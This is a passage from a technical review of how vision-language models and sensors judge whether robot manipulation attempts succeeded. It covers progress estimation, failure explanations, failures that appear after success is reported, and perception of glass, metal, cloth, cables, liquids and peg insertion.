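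A mean distance can also hide a few large errors. If 91.3% of the answers were 0.3 seconds off and the rest were 8 seconds off, the mean would be 0.97 seconds. An error of one second would hardly matter to someone looking for the dropped apple in a video, but if a robot pours 40 ml per second, stopping a second late adds 40 ml to the cup.

### Progress curves

Another way to locate a failure is to estimate at every moment how much of the task the robot has completed. These estimates form a progress curve when plotted over time. In the apple task, the curve should rise as the robot grasps and carries the apple, then drop at about 63 seconds.

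Researchers sometimes score such curves by how well the estimates match the order of the frames. That works for successful demonstrations, in which progress usually increases with time, but a model could score well by counting frames, and its curve would keep rising after the apple fell. Generative Value Learning therefore shuffles the frames before the VLM estimates the progress shown in each, so that the VLM has to rely on the content of the images.

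In Google's progress test, the model assigns each frame to one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Gemini Robotics ER 2 chose the correct band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The measure counts an answer in a neighbouring band as just as wrong as one at the opposite end of the scale, so many of the wrong answers may be near misses.

A model could score perfectly on this test and still be unable to judge success, because an attempt that stops at 85%, perhaps with the cup on the shelf but still in the gripper, belongs in the same band as a completed one. Google tests success detection separately, but its announcement does not compare ER 2's verdicts on the same attempts with and without the video, so the benefit of switching to raw video is unclear.

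Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation lists moment-finding and progress classification as available only in ER 2, which is still in preview. It warns that the models can produce incorrect information, especially when the prompt is ambiguous or the input differs from their training data. Google has shut down the previous version, ER 1.6, so outside researchers can no longer use it to check how much ER 2 has improved.

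A judge's probability of success can be mistaken for a measure of progress. Chen's software can score increasingly long segments from the start of an attempt and show how the result changes, but Chen stresses that RoboJev outputs the probability that the robot has completed the task. Halfway through a perfect attempt, that probability should be close to zero, while a progress estimate should be about 50%.

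### Explaining the failure

Several datasets give the cause of a failure as well as the verdict. AHA, which presents a VLM for explaining robot failures, creates failures by altering scripted movements in simulation, for instance so that the gripper does not close. The cause of each failure is therefore known without inferring it from images. RoboFAC consists of questions and answers about videos of attempts, and the real failures that FailBench took from it are classed as a bad grasp, a wrong position or a wrong orientation. ViFailback contains failures collected for diagnosis and later correction. REFLECT includes a written explanation of each of its 30 failures.

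A fixed list of categories makes scoring easy, because each answer only has to match a label. Guru and colleagues tested VLMs on simulated attempts to pick up an object in clutter, using one category for success and four for different failures. They labelled 200 attempts by each of three policies.

| Model | Average accuracy | Best result on one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 51.6% | 53.2% |
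| Gemini 3.1 | 51.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Molmo2 | 28.2% | 37.4% |

When the gripper had touched nothing, the models often answered that it had made contact and tried to grasp something. Gemini 3.1 made this mistake more than half the time. Gemma's error about the apple was similar, since both models described an event that normally happens in such a task but didn't happen here.

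ER 1.6 also classified more than half of the DreamZero policy's successes as grasping failures, whereas the judges in FailBench tended to mistake failures for successes. Four of the five options given to ER 1.6 described failures, which may have biased it towards choosing one. One could test this by first asking the model whether the robot succeeded, and asking for a cause only if it answers "no".

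Written explanations can cover failures that are not on any list, but they are harder to score. Qi and colleagues criticise AHA's evaluation for extracting answers with hand-written text patterns, which makes the score depend on the format of the response. For ARMOR, they instead used a language model to rate how closely an explanation matches the reference in meaning, and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

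ROUGE-L can score a wrong explanation higher than a correct one. If the reference is "the gripper did not close", the wrong answer "the gripper did close" shares four words with it in the same order and scores 0.89. "The fingers stayed open" is correct but shares only "the" and scores 0.22. The language model's rating should handle this case better, although it can also make mistakes.

### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

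Qi and colleagues scored ARMOR's verdicts and explanations separately. The table also includes a simpler version of the model that does not revise its answers.

| Test set | Verdict accuracy | Explanation rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench (simulated), no revision | 0.897 | 0.460 |
| RLBench (simulated), full ARMOR | 0.917 | 0.718 |
| ManiSkill (simulated) | 0.990 | 0.673 |
| Sparrow (real warehouse robot) | 0.733 | 0.503 |
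| ARMBench (real warehouse robot) | 0.725 | 0.698 |

Without revision, the model's verdicts were far better than its explanations, with a verdict accuracy of 0.897 and an explanation rating of 0.460. If the rating were the share of correct explanations, at least 44% of the attempts would have had a correct verdict and a wrong explanation. For the full version, the minimum would be 20%. These percentages are only a rough guide because the ratings measure similarity in meaning.

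The high verdict scores in simulation also warrant caution. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the models that Qi and colleagues tested for comparison, had an accuracy of only 0.067 on RLBench and 0.010 on ManiSkill. If it scored so low because it always answered "success", then a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 0.933 and 0.990, as high as ARMOR or slightly higher. Answers in the wrong format could also explain these low scores. LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.500 on both warehouse sets, which is what a constant answer would give on balanced data.

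In an example from Qi and colleagues, ARMOR correctly detected a failure in the first round but gave the wrong reason. It then changed the reason to fit the verdict and finally gave an accurate explanation. On RLBench, the average rating rose from 0.475 before revision to 0.676 after one round and 0.717 after three.

Qi and colleagues observe that the explanation usually changes to match the verdict, because the model has more training data for verdicts. An explanation that agrees with the verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. If the model first answers "failure" when the robot succeeded, revision could produce a consistent account of a mistake the robot never made. This risk is greatest for judges that rarely answer "success", such as RoboFAC-7B.

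Separate averages for verdicts and explanations do not show how often a judge gets both right. To measure that, researchers would have to count the attempts for which the judge gives the right verdict, moment and cause. In the apple video, "failure, because the robot never picked up the apple" would count as a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. A robot that acted on that explanation might change how it grasps the apple, when it needs to hold on to the apple until it reaches the bowl.

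## Failures that appear after success is reported

A judge can correctly report that a cup is on a shelf, and the cup can still fall after the recording stops. The definition of success determines whether the verdict counts as an error. Under Chen's end-of-attempt definition, a later fall would not change the label. But if the robot's next step is to pour coffee into the cup, the cup has to stay where it is.

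### What undoes a result

Some objects are left in positions they cannot hold. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* describes a simulated stack of three blocks that passed its success checker and was falling within 60 ms. Each block was close enough to the centre of the one below, but the offsets added up. If the blocks are 5 cm wide and each sits 2 cm to the right of the one below, any two adjacent blocks would be stable on their own. With three, the combined centre of mass of the upper two lies 3 cm from the centre of the bottom block, 0.5 cm beyond its edge.

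Small objects topple quickly when nothing impedes them. A thin rod 20 cm tall that leans 0.1° past its balance point takes about 0.6 seconds to lean 10°. Rolling can start more slowly, and a soft support can give way gradually. An object can also tip over whatever holds it. *StressDream* (2026), which tests policies on generated video, includes a task in which a real robot puts a knife in a lightweight plastic bowl. The attempt fails if the knife falls out or the bowl tips over.

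Stored elastic energy is a second cause of these failures. A door pushed against a rubber seal can spring open again, and a latch that has not fully engaged can slip. A door about to swing back is motionless for an instant at its furthest point, so a single speed reading can wrongly suggest success.

A slow leak takes much longer to show. If a badly closed bottle loses one 0.05 ml drop every 20 seconds, a 10-second video has only a 50% chance of showing a drop, even though the bottle loses 9 ml in an hour.

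The robot's own arm can also undo the result. A finger may drag the cup along as the gripper withdraws, or the arm may knock it over minutes later while reaching for something else. Watching the cup while the arm is still would not reveal that risk.

### How often success is lost

Simulation gives the clearest figures, because software can check the state at every step. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) compared how often policies reached a successful state at any point with how often they ended in one, using 128 attempts per test. One group of policies learned from the benchmark's hand-written rewards and the other from rewards the researchers derived from videos.

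| Task | Hand-written reward: reached / at the end | Video-derived reward: reached / at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | about 100% / 84% | 95% / 93% |
| Stack a cube on another | 73% / 52% | 98% / 95% |
| Stand a peg upright | 98% / 47% | 59% / 5% |
| Place a sphere | 55% / 55% | 91% / 75% |

With the hand-written reward, more than half of the attempts that stood the peg upright lost that success before the end. A judge would report 98% success for this policy if it used only the best moment of each attempt, but 47% if it used only the last frame. Both figures follow from the published averages.

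Not all of these losses are objects falling after release. The benchmark accepts an upright peg that the robot is still holding, and the robot keeps moving after it first succeeds, so it may have tilted the peg again. Atasever and colleagues explain the loss only for their own policy, which often let go of the peg before it had settled. They had set the tolerance for "upright" at 15.9° by fitting it to successful attempts, but the peg tips over at 11.8°.

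A lower estimate comes from the repaired checkers in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, which require success to last one second. For five policies on RoboTwin 2.0, the published counts imply that between 0.8% and 3.1% of the originally recorded successes failed this requirement. The lowest figure represents two failed attempts and the highest represents 15. In a typical case, a phone tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand. The robot kept moving during that second, so it may have caused some of the failures. The figures also exclude objects that fell later.

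*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) monitored seven policies in simulation with a set of safety rules, one of which requires every released object to settle. Even successful attempts broke a rule in 0.7 to 4.1% of the situations where one applied. That range does not show how often released objects failed to settle, because it combines all the rules, and the collision rule applied far more often than the settling rule. On the RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks, the collision rule applied 8 to 19 times per attempt and the settling rule only about twice.

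No one appears to have published rates of late failures for real robots, including commercial picking systems, either by cause or by delay. *OPA-Pack* reports a 2% failure rate, but this covers failed picks, not items that shifted or fell after the robot placed them.

### Let go, withdraw, then judge

The simplest defence is to delay the verdict until the robot no longer supports the object. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) tests language models that control robots by writing programs. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to hang a tool on a frame. It lined up the tool's ring, opened the gripper and withdrew. The tool ended up lying almost horizontally against the frame instead of hanging from it, which images taken before the release could not have shown.

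Researchers define release in different ways. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), a method for learning hand skills from a human video, requires the contact force on the robot's hand to be below 0.1 N at the end of a placement. This is better evidence of release than a command to open the gripper. But a finger one millimetre from the object exerts no force on it and can still hit it as the hand withdraws, so a judge should also wait until the hand is clear of the object before reporting success.

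Ending an attempt as soon as it succeeds can hide later failures. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), a person stops the robot once it has succeeded, which for placements means that the object is stable and the robot has let go. The policy then has no chance to knock the object over, so the evaluator can't tell whether it would have.

### Require the result to hold

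The result has to last after the robot withdraws. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) distinguishes reaching a goal at any time during an attempt from being at the goal when the attempt ends. In its lifting task, a robot must hold a cube within 2 cm and 22° of a target. The paper counts only the end state as full success, because keeping the cube at the target is much harder than reaching it briefly.

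The end state is still a single moment. A hold time *h* makes the requirement stricter. If μ(*t*) means that the cup is on the shelf at time *t*, there are four possible rules for an attempt that ends at time *T*:

| Rule | Condition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reached once | μ(*t*) is true for some *t* | The cup may fall at once |
| True at the end | μ(*T*) is true | The cup may be about to fall |
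| Held once | μ is true from some *s* to *s* + *h* | The arm may knock the cup over later in the attempt |
| Held at the end | μ is true from *T* − *h* to *T* | The cup may fall after *T* |

The repaired checkers use the third rule with *h* = 1 second. An early simulation benchmark, *ManiSkill* (2021), also required results to last. A robot had to open a cabinet door to 90% of its range, and the door then had to stay still for a period, so a door that swung straight back did not count.

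Some checkers measure an object's speed instead of waiting to see whether it stays in place. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, accepts a placement if the object has the right position, contact and release, moves at less than 0.08 m/s, and turns at less than 1 radian per second. A falling object exceeds the speed limit within about 8 ms, but an object sliding at 0.07 m/s would pass, and so would a door at the turning point of its swing. Applying the same limits throughout a hold time would catch the door but could still miss a slow slide, so the checker should also compare the object's position at the start and end of the hold.

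A judge can also wait for an event, such as all motion stopping, instead of a fixed time. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026), a robot pulls a mug into a marked square, and the mug must still be inside after all motion has stopped. Such a rule needs a time limit in case something never stops moving. Huang and colleagues give released objects five seconds to settle. The rule must also specify where the object should settle, because a ball that rolls off a shelf eventually comes to rest on the floor.

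Requiring success in every frame of a hold can cause false failures because even when errors on single frames are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of frames. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with grasps. The simulator's contact signal could vanish for one frame while the object was still in the gripper. Their monitor ignores such a gap if the gripper and the object never separated.

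### How long to wait

Suppose late failures arrive with a mean delay of 4 seconds, and an object that has not yet fallen is always equally likely to fall in the next second. The share of late failures that appear within *t* seconds is then

1 − exp(−*t*/4)

Waiting 2 seconds catches 39% of these late failures, and waiting 10 seconds catches 92%. The table shows what this means for 100 apparent successes, 10 of which will fail later, assuming the judge recognises every failure that happens while it is watching.

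| Wait | Late failures caught | Late failures missed | False share of accepted successes | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 s | 39% | 6.1 | 6.3% | 3 min |
| 4 s | 63% | 3.7 | 3.9% | 7 min |
| 10 s | 92% | 0.8 | 0.9% | 17 min |
| 20 s | 99% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 33 min |

Going from 10 to 20 seconds doubles the waiting time and catches less than one more failure. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a missed failure takes to fix. If a share *p* of apparent successes fail later and each missed failure takes *C* seconds to fix, waiting *t* seconds and fixing missed failures takes an average of about *t* + *pC* · exp(−*t*/4) seconds per attempt. The best waiting time is then 4 · ln(*pC*/4). With *p* = 0.1, the best wait is about 4 seconds if a missed failure takes two minutes to fix, about 11 seconds if it takes ten minutes, and zero if it takes less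 than 40 seconds.

Real delays may not follow this curve, and the mean alone isn't enough to decide how long to wait. Suppose 90% of late failures, such as toppling stacks, have a mean delay of half a second, and the other 10% have a mean delay of 35.5 seconds. The overall mean is still 4 seconds, and waiting 10 seconds still catches 92% of late failures. But waiting 2 seconds now catches 89%, so the extra eight seconds catch few additional failures.

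To choose a waiting time, researchers would have to leave the camera running after many apparent successes and record when each failure occurred. Timing only the successes would show how long good placements take to settle, but not how late bad ones fail. An external camera can often keep recording while the robot starts its next task, which reduces the time lost, but the arm may then block the view or knock the object over.

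### Check earlier steps again

In a long task, the robot can check an earlier result just before it relies on it. If it puts a cup on a shelf, spends 30 seconds fetching a jug and then looks at the cup before pouring, the check requires one image and no extra waiting. On the 4-second curve, more than 99.9% of late failures would have appeared by then. The check also covers anything the arm knocked over in the meantime.

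If each of ten completed steps has an independent 2% chance of coming undone before the task ends, about 18% of attempts will finish with at least one step undone. Huang and colleagues found that policies broke safety rules in about 3% of the relevant situations in single-step tasks and 7.5% in long ones. This suggests that longer tasks are less reliable at each step, but it does not show how often completed steps came undone.

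Some conditions must still hold when an attempt is scored, while others only need to have been met once. In several *ManipScope* tasks, the robot places an object and then presses a bell, and the object must still be in place at scoring. In another task, the robot has to lift a pot and set it on a pad. The checker records that the pot rose more than 6 cm, since the robot will have lowered it again by the end of the task.

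If a second check finds that the cup has fallen, the software should send the robot back to repeat the step and also withdraw the recorded success. Otherwise the failed placement stays in the success rate and in any training data selected using that verdict. Rewards need separate treatment because a robot that received a new reward each time it restored the cup could collect more by repeatedly knocking it over. Atasever and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each stage of a task only once and never lowering the count of completed stages. That count is suitable for training, but it does not show whether the earlier stages are still complete.

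A new check can also cause failures. In a simulated task from *Alignment Drives Reuse*, a robot had to put a mug on a coffee machine's tray. A revised program stopped the arm whenever the gripper no longer detected the mug. The revision passed its tests on eight training cases, but the newly successful attempt never triggered the check. When the researchers added the check to a program that had previously worked, the arm stopped too early on its way down and the mug ended up outside the tray. The program succeeded again when they removed only that check.

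### How long a result has to last

How long a result needs to last depends partly on the task, so watching for longer cannot determine it. *DexEngine* (2026), which turns human demonstrations into robot data, requires a simulated object to stay lifted for at least 0.3 seconds and a pouring pose to last 0.2 seconds. *ARMFUL* (2026), a method for picking up large objects with the whole arm, requires a real robot to hold the object off the table for at least 2 seconds. Some of its grasps pass a lifting test but drop the object when the researchers shake or push it.

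*Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) requires a Rubik's cube stacked on a block to stay up throughout an observation period after release. That is a reasonable test of stacking, but a shop would need goods to stay on a shelf for days. A lid may only have to stay tight until someone drinks from the bottle, or it may have to stay tight during a journey in a bag. If the instruction is only "close the bottle", two judges can watch the same slow leak and disagree about whether the robot succeeded, without either misreading the images.

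## Measurements on transparent, reflective, deformable and liquid objects

Most examples so far involve a rigid, opaque cup. With a glass, a steel cup, a towel, a cable or some water, the outcome may be unclear even when a well-placed camera captures the right moment. Most measurements on these materials test how well sensors and models perceive them. There is less evidence on how well judges assess attempts with them, so the effect on verdicts is often inferred.

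### Glass in depth images

A drinking glass lets most light through and bends it, so the pixels that cover it mostly show a distorted background. *ClearGrasp* (Sajjan, Moore et al., 2019) describes two errors that depth cameras make on transparent objects. Where the glass reflects a bright light, the camera often returns no depth. Elsewhere, light passes through the glass and the camera returns the distance to the surface behind it.

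A background reading is harder to notice than a missing value because it looks like an ordinary measurement. Suppose a camera looks down at 30° at a glass on a table. If we ignore refraction, the line of sight through a point 6 cm up the glass meets the table 12 cm farther on. The camera reports that longer distance, just as it would if the table were empty. Software that uses depth to check whether the robot has put the glass on the table would return a false failure. If the task was to clear the table, the same reading would cause a false success.

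Sajjan and colleagues collected 286 real test images of transparent objects. To find the correct depth, they replaced each object with an identical spray-painted copy and photographed the scene again. From the colour image, their networks estimate which pixels show transparent surfaces, which way those surfaces face and where their edges are. Software then discards the camera's depth readings on those pixels and reconstructs the surfaces from the estimates and the surrounding depth. The average error was 29 mm on objects from the training set and 22 mm on new objects, which were smaller.

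In 50 attempts per condition, the reconstruction raised the success rate of a two-fingered gripper from 12% to 72% and that of a suction gripper from 64% to 86%. A gripper can tolerate a 2 cm error if its fingers open wide enough, but a judge cannot use a depth map with that much error to check for a 2 mm gap under a glass.

TransCG, a later dataset, has 23,524 test images from 52 scenes. On its transparent objects, the cameras returned no depth for 19% of pixels, and the other readings were off by 32 mm on average, according to Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MIR-Depth*. Their network makes a first estimate from the colour image, the raw depth and the object's outline. It then compares candidate distances, some close to that estimate and some far from it, and adjusts the result in eight steps. They compared it with earlier networks on TransCG and on four datasets that none of the networks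 had trained on:

| Mean depth error on transparent objects | TransCG | TODD | HouseCat6D | TRansPose | ClearPose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP-Net (trained on ordinary scenes) | 38 mm | 88 mm | 104 mm | 148 mm | 178 mm |
| DFNet (trained on TransCG) | 13 mm | 69 mm | 45 mm | 116 mm | 128 mm |
| ReMake (trained on TransCG) | 8 mm | 37 mm | 40 mm | 78 mm | 309 mm |
| MIR-Depth (trained on TransCG) | 7 mm | 33 mm | 36 mm | 73 mm | 122 mm |

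MIR-Depth's error was 5 to 18 times as large on the unfamiliar datasets as on TransCG, although the averaging method also differed slightly. The error measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another laboratory.

A network that completes a depth map also adds no new measurement. Fu and colleagues note that a clear object against a uniform background may have almost no visible edges, so even a person could not determine its exact shape from one frame. The network then has to rely on what such objects usually look like. If nearly all the glasses in its training images stand on a surface, it may reconstruct a glass held just above a shelf as standing on it. Average depth errors do not show how often it would make this mistake.

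Other recent networks also help robots grasp transparent and reflective objects by improving depth measurements. *HDCNet* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase of up to 60% in grasp success, and *DCIRNet* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 44%. Better depth would plausibly also help a judge of task success, but grasping experiments do not test this.

### One task with three kinds of cup

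In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm on hanging up a plastic, a steel and a glass cup. They trained policies with different kinds of input and ran each policy 20 times on each cup. StereoPolicy itself uses the two images from a stereo camera without first calculating a depth map.

| Policy input | Plastic | Steel | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour image per view | 12/20 | 10/20 | 1/20 |
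| Colour and depth | 11/20 | 8/20 | 0/20 |
| 3D points from depth (DP3) | 8/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Stereo images, features simply joined | 13/20 | 9/20 | 1/20 |
| Stereo images, compared by StereoPolicy | 15/20 | 13/20 | 3/20 |

The glass cup was entirely missing from the depth data in one example from Han and colleagues. But missing depth cannot fully explain the failures, because the policy that used only colour images also fell from 12 successes to 1. The glass cup may have been hard to see in the colour images, or harder to grip. StereoPolicy's lead with glass is only two successes, which could easily be due to chance.

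Steel caused a smaller drop in success. Across the seven methods Han and colleagues compared, the robot succeeded in 77 of 140 attempts with plastic and 57 of 140 with steel.

RoboJev and the judges in FailBench work from ordinary images or video, so holes in a depth map cannot explain their errors, but glass could still mislead them in colour images.

Han and colleagues' attempts keep the task the same while changing the material, so running a judge on them would be a natural way to test whether material affects its accuracy. But only 5 of the 140 glass attempts succeeded, which is too few to measure how well a judge recognises success.

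### Reflections on metal and glass

Polished metal reflects its surroundings, and the reflections shift when the camera moves. On a steel cup with a radius of 4 cm, the reflection of a distant lamp appears about 2 cm behind the surface. If a stereo camera matches that bright spot between its two images, it places that part of the cup about 2 cm too far away. The error can be larger on a flat, polished tray, where the reflection of a lamp 1 m above the tray appears 1 m below it.

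Reflections can also mislead a judge that uses only colour. The mirror image of a cup may look like a second cup, and a highlight sliding across the metal may look like movement. But a reflection can sometimes help the judge tell whether a cup is resting on a polished tray. A resting cup touches its mirror image, while a cup held 1 cm above the tray appears 2 cm above its image.

Polarisation cameras can provide additional evidence. Light reflected from glass is often partly polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others. The camera measures brightness through filters at four angles and calculates the polarised share of the light:

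*P* = √((*I*₀ − *I*₉₀)² + (*I*₄₅ − *I*₁₃₅)²) / (*I*₀ + *I*₉₀)

If the light intensities measured through a polariser at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are 120, 100, 80 and 100, the degree of linear polarisation, *P*, is 0.2. A pane of glass may stand out in an image of *P* even when it is almost invisible in a colour image. Bare metal usually polarises light less, so this method may be less useful for a steel cup.

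In *PolarVLM*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether polarisation data help a VLM answer questions about glass and reflections. They trained an older open model on the same questions with and without these data. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Overall | Counting glass | Recognising reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, colour only | 5.38 | 4.81 | 3.71 |
| Trained model, colour only | 4.85 | 5.65 | 3.23 |
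| Trained model, colour and polarisation | 6.08 | 7.57 | 4.09 |

GPT-4.1's counting score rose to 7.16 when a separate program used polarisation to mark the glass, so a VLM can benefit from polarisation without retraining. GPT-4o-mini also helped write the benchmark's text, which makes its grades less independent. The models are older than today's strongest judges, and none of the questions is about whether a robot completed a task.

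### Cloth

A rigid cup keeps its shape when a robot moves it, so software can compare its position with a target. A towel can take many shapes, and its folds hide parts of it. Researchers can score folding by the area the cloth covers, the positions of its corners or other keypoints, or a person's rating.

Covered area is a suitable measure of success for spreading out a cloth. A flat 40 by 40 cm napkin covers 1,600 cm² when viewed from above, and any crumpling reduces that. Area alone is a weak test of folding, because a napkin folded in half and a crumpled one can both cover 800 cm².

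Comparing the outline with a target is stricter. A common score divides the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose the target is a folded napkin measuring 20 by 40 cm. A perfect fold left 2 cm to the side scores 720/880, or 0.82. If the crease is 1 cm off-centre, the upper edge ends 2 cm short of the lower one, but the napkin can still score 800/840, or 0.95. The worse fold therefore scores higher unless software lines up the outlines first.

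Measuring the distance between corners that should meet would reveal the 2 cm error in the second case. But in a good fold, the upper corners hide the lower ones from a camera above, so software may have to infer where the lower corners are. People can judge whether the fold looks neat enough, but they may disagree about how neat it has to be.

A high area or keypoint score does not show that a VLM could judge the same fold. The closest evidence is a grasping test by Amargant and colleagues, in which GPT-4o missed deformable objects more often than rigid ones. That test did not involve folding, so applying its result to a folded towel is an inference.

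### Cables

A cable is also flexible and thin. With the focal length used earlier, a 5 mm cable spans only three pixels from 1 m away. Where the cable crosses itself, the upper strand hides the lower one, and a clip can block the view of whether the cable lies inside it or on top.

The measure depends on the task. Inserting a plug succeeds if the plug is fully seated, which may depend on the last millimetre. For routing a cable through clips, software can score the fraction of clips that hold the cable or require that all of them do. A cable in nine of ten clips scores 90% by the first measure and fails by the second. Keypoints along the cable can show its path, but their average distance from the intended path may be small even if the cable has slipped out of one clip.

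Chen's test on a familiar robot provides some direct evidence on judging cable tasks. It included two new tasks, removing a cable from a clip and placing a ring on a peg, with 40 attempts at each. RoboJev's balanced accuracy over both tasks was 92.5%, which means six errors if half of the 80 attempts were successes. Anywhere from none to all six of those errors could have been on the cable task, so accuracy on that task could have been anywhere from 85% to 100%.

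Unclipping is probably one of the easier cable tasks to judge, because success visibly separates the cable from the clip. FailBench also includes cable clipping, but Navasardyan and colleagues report scores by source, and the sources mix different tasks. The low scores they report on assembly suggest that judges would struggle to tell whether a connector is fully seated. This is an inference from other tight-fitting parts, since the scores do not isolate cables.

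### Liquid levels

An opaque cup may hide the surface of the liquid inside it. A camera looking down at 30° over the near rim of a cup 8 cm wide can see the far wall to a depth of 8 × tan 30°, or 4.6 cm. If the cup is 10 cm deep and half full, the surface is 5 cm below the rim, so the cup looks the same as an empty one. At 60°, the camera could see the surface at any level.

The level of clear water is difficult to measure with a depth camera, even from above. Deng and Chen (2026) found in *RadarEye* that the camera could return no reading from the water's surface, or a distorted one because it saw through the water. Water makes the bottom of a cup appear about a quarter closer to the surface than it is, so a camera that detects the bottom instead of the surface would measure 6 cm of water as 1.5 cm.

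Deng and Chen measured the water level as a robot filled a container, using a ruler on the inner wall as the reference. The median error was 2.1 cm with a depth camera and 0.35 cm with radar, or about 106 ml and 18 ml in a cup 8 cm wide. An ultrasonic sensor had an error of 4.3 cm.

A camera can do much better when the liquid is easy to see. In *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025), software finds the liquid by its colour and compares its height and width with those of a full container. It measured the filling level of dyed water in a transparent container to within about 1%. This result does not apply to clear water or an opaque mug.

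Motion also causes errors because it tilts the liquid's surface. If a robot accelerates an 8 cm wide cup of water at 1 m/s² while carrying it, the surface tilts by almost 6° and the water is about 8 mm higher on one side than on the other. *Phys-Liquid* (2025) provides 97,200 simulated images for estimating the shape and volume of liquids in moving containers. *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,916 labelled photographs for detecting containers and estimating liquid levels, but finds it unsuitable for telling apart several layers of liquid. Such labels help train a model to find the surface, but they do not record whether a robot completed a pour.

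### Did the amount change?

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 VLMs on frames from 384 videos in which people poured liquid into another glass, reshaped modelling dough, or moved coins and straws. The task was to determine whether the amount, size, number or length had stayed the same. It stayed the same in half of the videos and changed in the matching half.

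Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. The models scored between about 20% and 69%, compared with 98% for people. Many models tended to answer "the same". When Luo and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank images, the 62 models they tested still mostly gave that answer.

The researchers also counted how often a model judged both videos of a matching pair correctly. This exposes the habit, because a model that always answers "the same" scores zero, while random guessing scores 11%. Of the 112 models, 82 scored below 10%, and only three scored above 33%: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better.

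Using up to 16 frames instead of 3 gave no reliable improvement. For liquid and dough, evenly spaced frames worked better than frames people chose as informative.

These results suggest that a model biased towards answering "the same" could miss a spill when it compares the water in a jug before a pour with the water in a glass afterwards. But the overall scores combine liquids with coins, straws and dough, and the videos do not show robots, so the size of this risk in judging robot pouring is unknown.

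### Pouring the right amount without spilling

When the instruction specifies an amount, a scale can clearly measure success. *FlowVLA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on pouring 100, 200 or 300 g of water from a coffee pot. A scale under the receiving container measured the result, but the robot could not use it while pouring. The average error was 13.1 g. In 53.7% of attempts, the robot completed the task and poured within 10% of the requested amount.

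Yang and colleagues explain that cameras alone are a poor guide to when a robot should stop pouring, because the images and the robot's posture barely change during a steady pour while the amount poured keeps growing. Two moments can therefore look almost the same even though the robot should continue at one and stop at the other. Their system also uses force readings from the robot's wrist.

A judge looking at the finished pour must also detect small differences. For a target of 100 g, the 10% tolerance allows an error of 10 g, which changes the water level in a cup 8 cm across by only 2 mm. The depth camera in Deng and Chen's experiment had a median error about ten times as large, and even the radar's was larger than 2 mm. Liquid also keeps flowing while the robot tips the pot back upright, so an image taken at the start of that movement can show less liquid than the cup finally holds.

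The amount in the cup does not show whether the robot spilled anything, since it may have poured extra to make up for the loss. *Robot Pouring* (2025), a study of why robots spill, notes that detecting whether a spill occurred is an easier perception task than counting the spilled particles. Even detection can be hard with clear water. A 5 ml spill that spreads to a depth of 1 mm is about 8 cm across, and it may show as a dark patch on wood but be almost invisible on a glossy white table. If the instruction is to pour 100 g without spilling, a judge needs evidence of both how much is in the cup and whether the table is dry.

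## Experiments with touch, force and sound

Scales under the jug and the cup could show whether a robot has poured 100 g of water without spilling any. If the jug loses 105 g and the cup gains 100 g, 5 g went somewhere else, even if no puddle is visible in the images. Other sensors can also supply evidence of events the images miss, such as contact hidden between closed fingers or an object falling between two frames.

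### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can reveal out of the camera's view | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingertip touch sensor | How an object deforms a soft pad | Contact and slip inside a closed hand | Which object the hand holds |
| Wrist force and torque sensor | Push, pull and twist between arm and gripper | Seating, jamming, the weight of a held object | Which surface is pushing back |
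| Motor current and gripper opening | Effort of the motors, distance between the fingers | Whether the fingers stopped on something | Thin objects, and small forces lost in gear friction |
| Microphone | Sound | A click, a drop, running water | Quiet events, and where a noise came from |
| Scale | Weight resting on it | The amount poured | Where the rest went |

GelSight is a fingertip sensor in which a small camera films the back of a soft, coated gel. Coloured lights shine on the gel from several sides, so any dent shows up as a change in shading. *The Feeling of Success* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2017) used a version in which 1,280 pixels covered 24 mm of fingertip. An object that slips by half a millimetre moves about 27 pixels in such an image, compared with 0.3 pixels in the image from an external camera 1 m away with the focal length used earlier. Slip can also show as a shrinking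 contact area or as stretching of the gel.

### A peg in the hole and a peg on the rim

Suppose a robot has to fit a peg into a hole 3 mm deep. Its fingers hide the hole, and to a camera 1 m away, a seated peg appears less than two pixels lower than one resting on the rim. The robot's wrist sensor records the upward force on the peg, with the peg's weight subtracted.

| Stage | Peg that goes in | Peg that stays on the rim |
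|---|---|---|
| Moving through the air | 0 N | 0 N |
| Touching the board | Force rises to 5 N | Force rises to 5 N |
| Sliding sideways to find the hole | Force drops briefly as the peg falls in | Force stays near 5 N |
| Pushing down | Gripper sinks to 3 mm below first contact, then force rises to 10 N | Force rises to 10 N at the same height |
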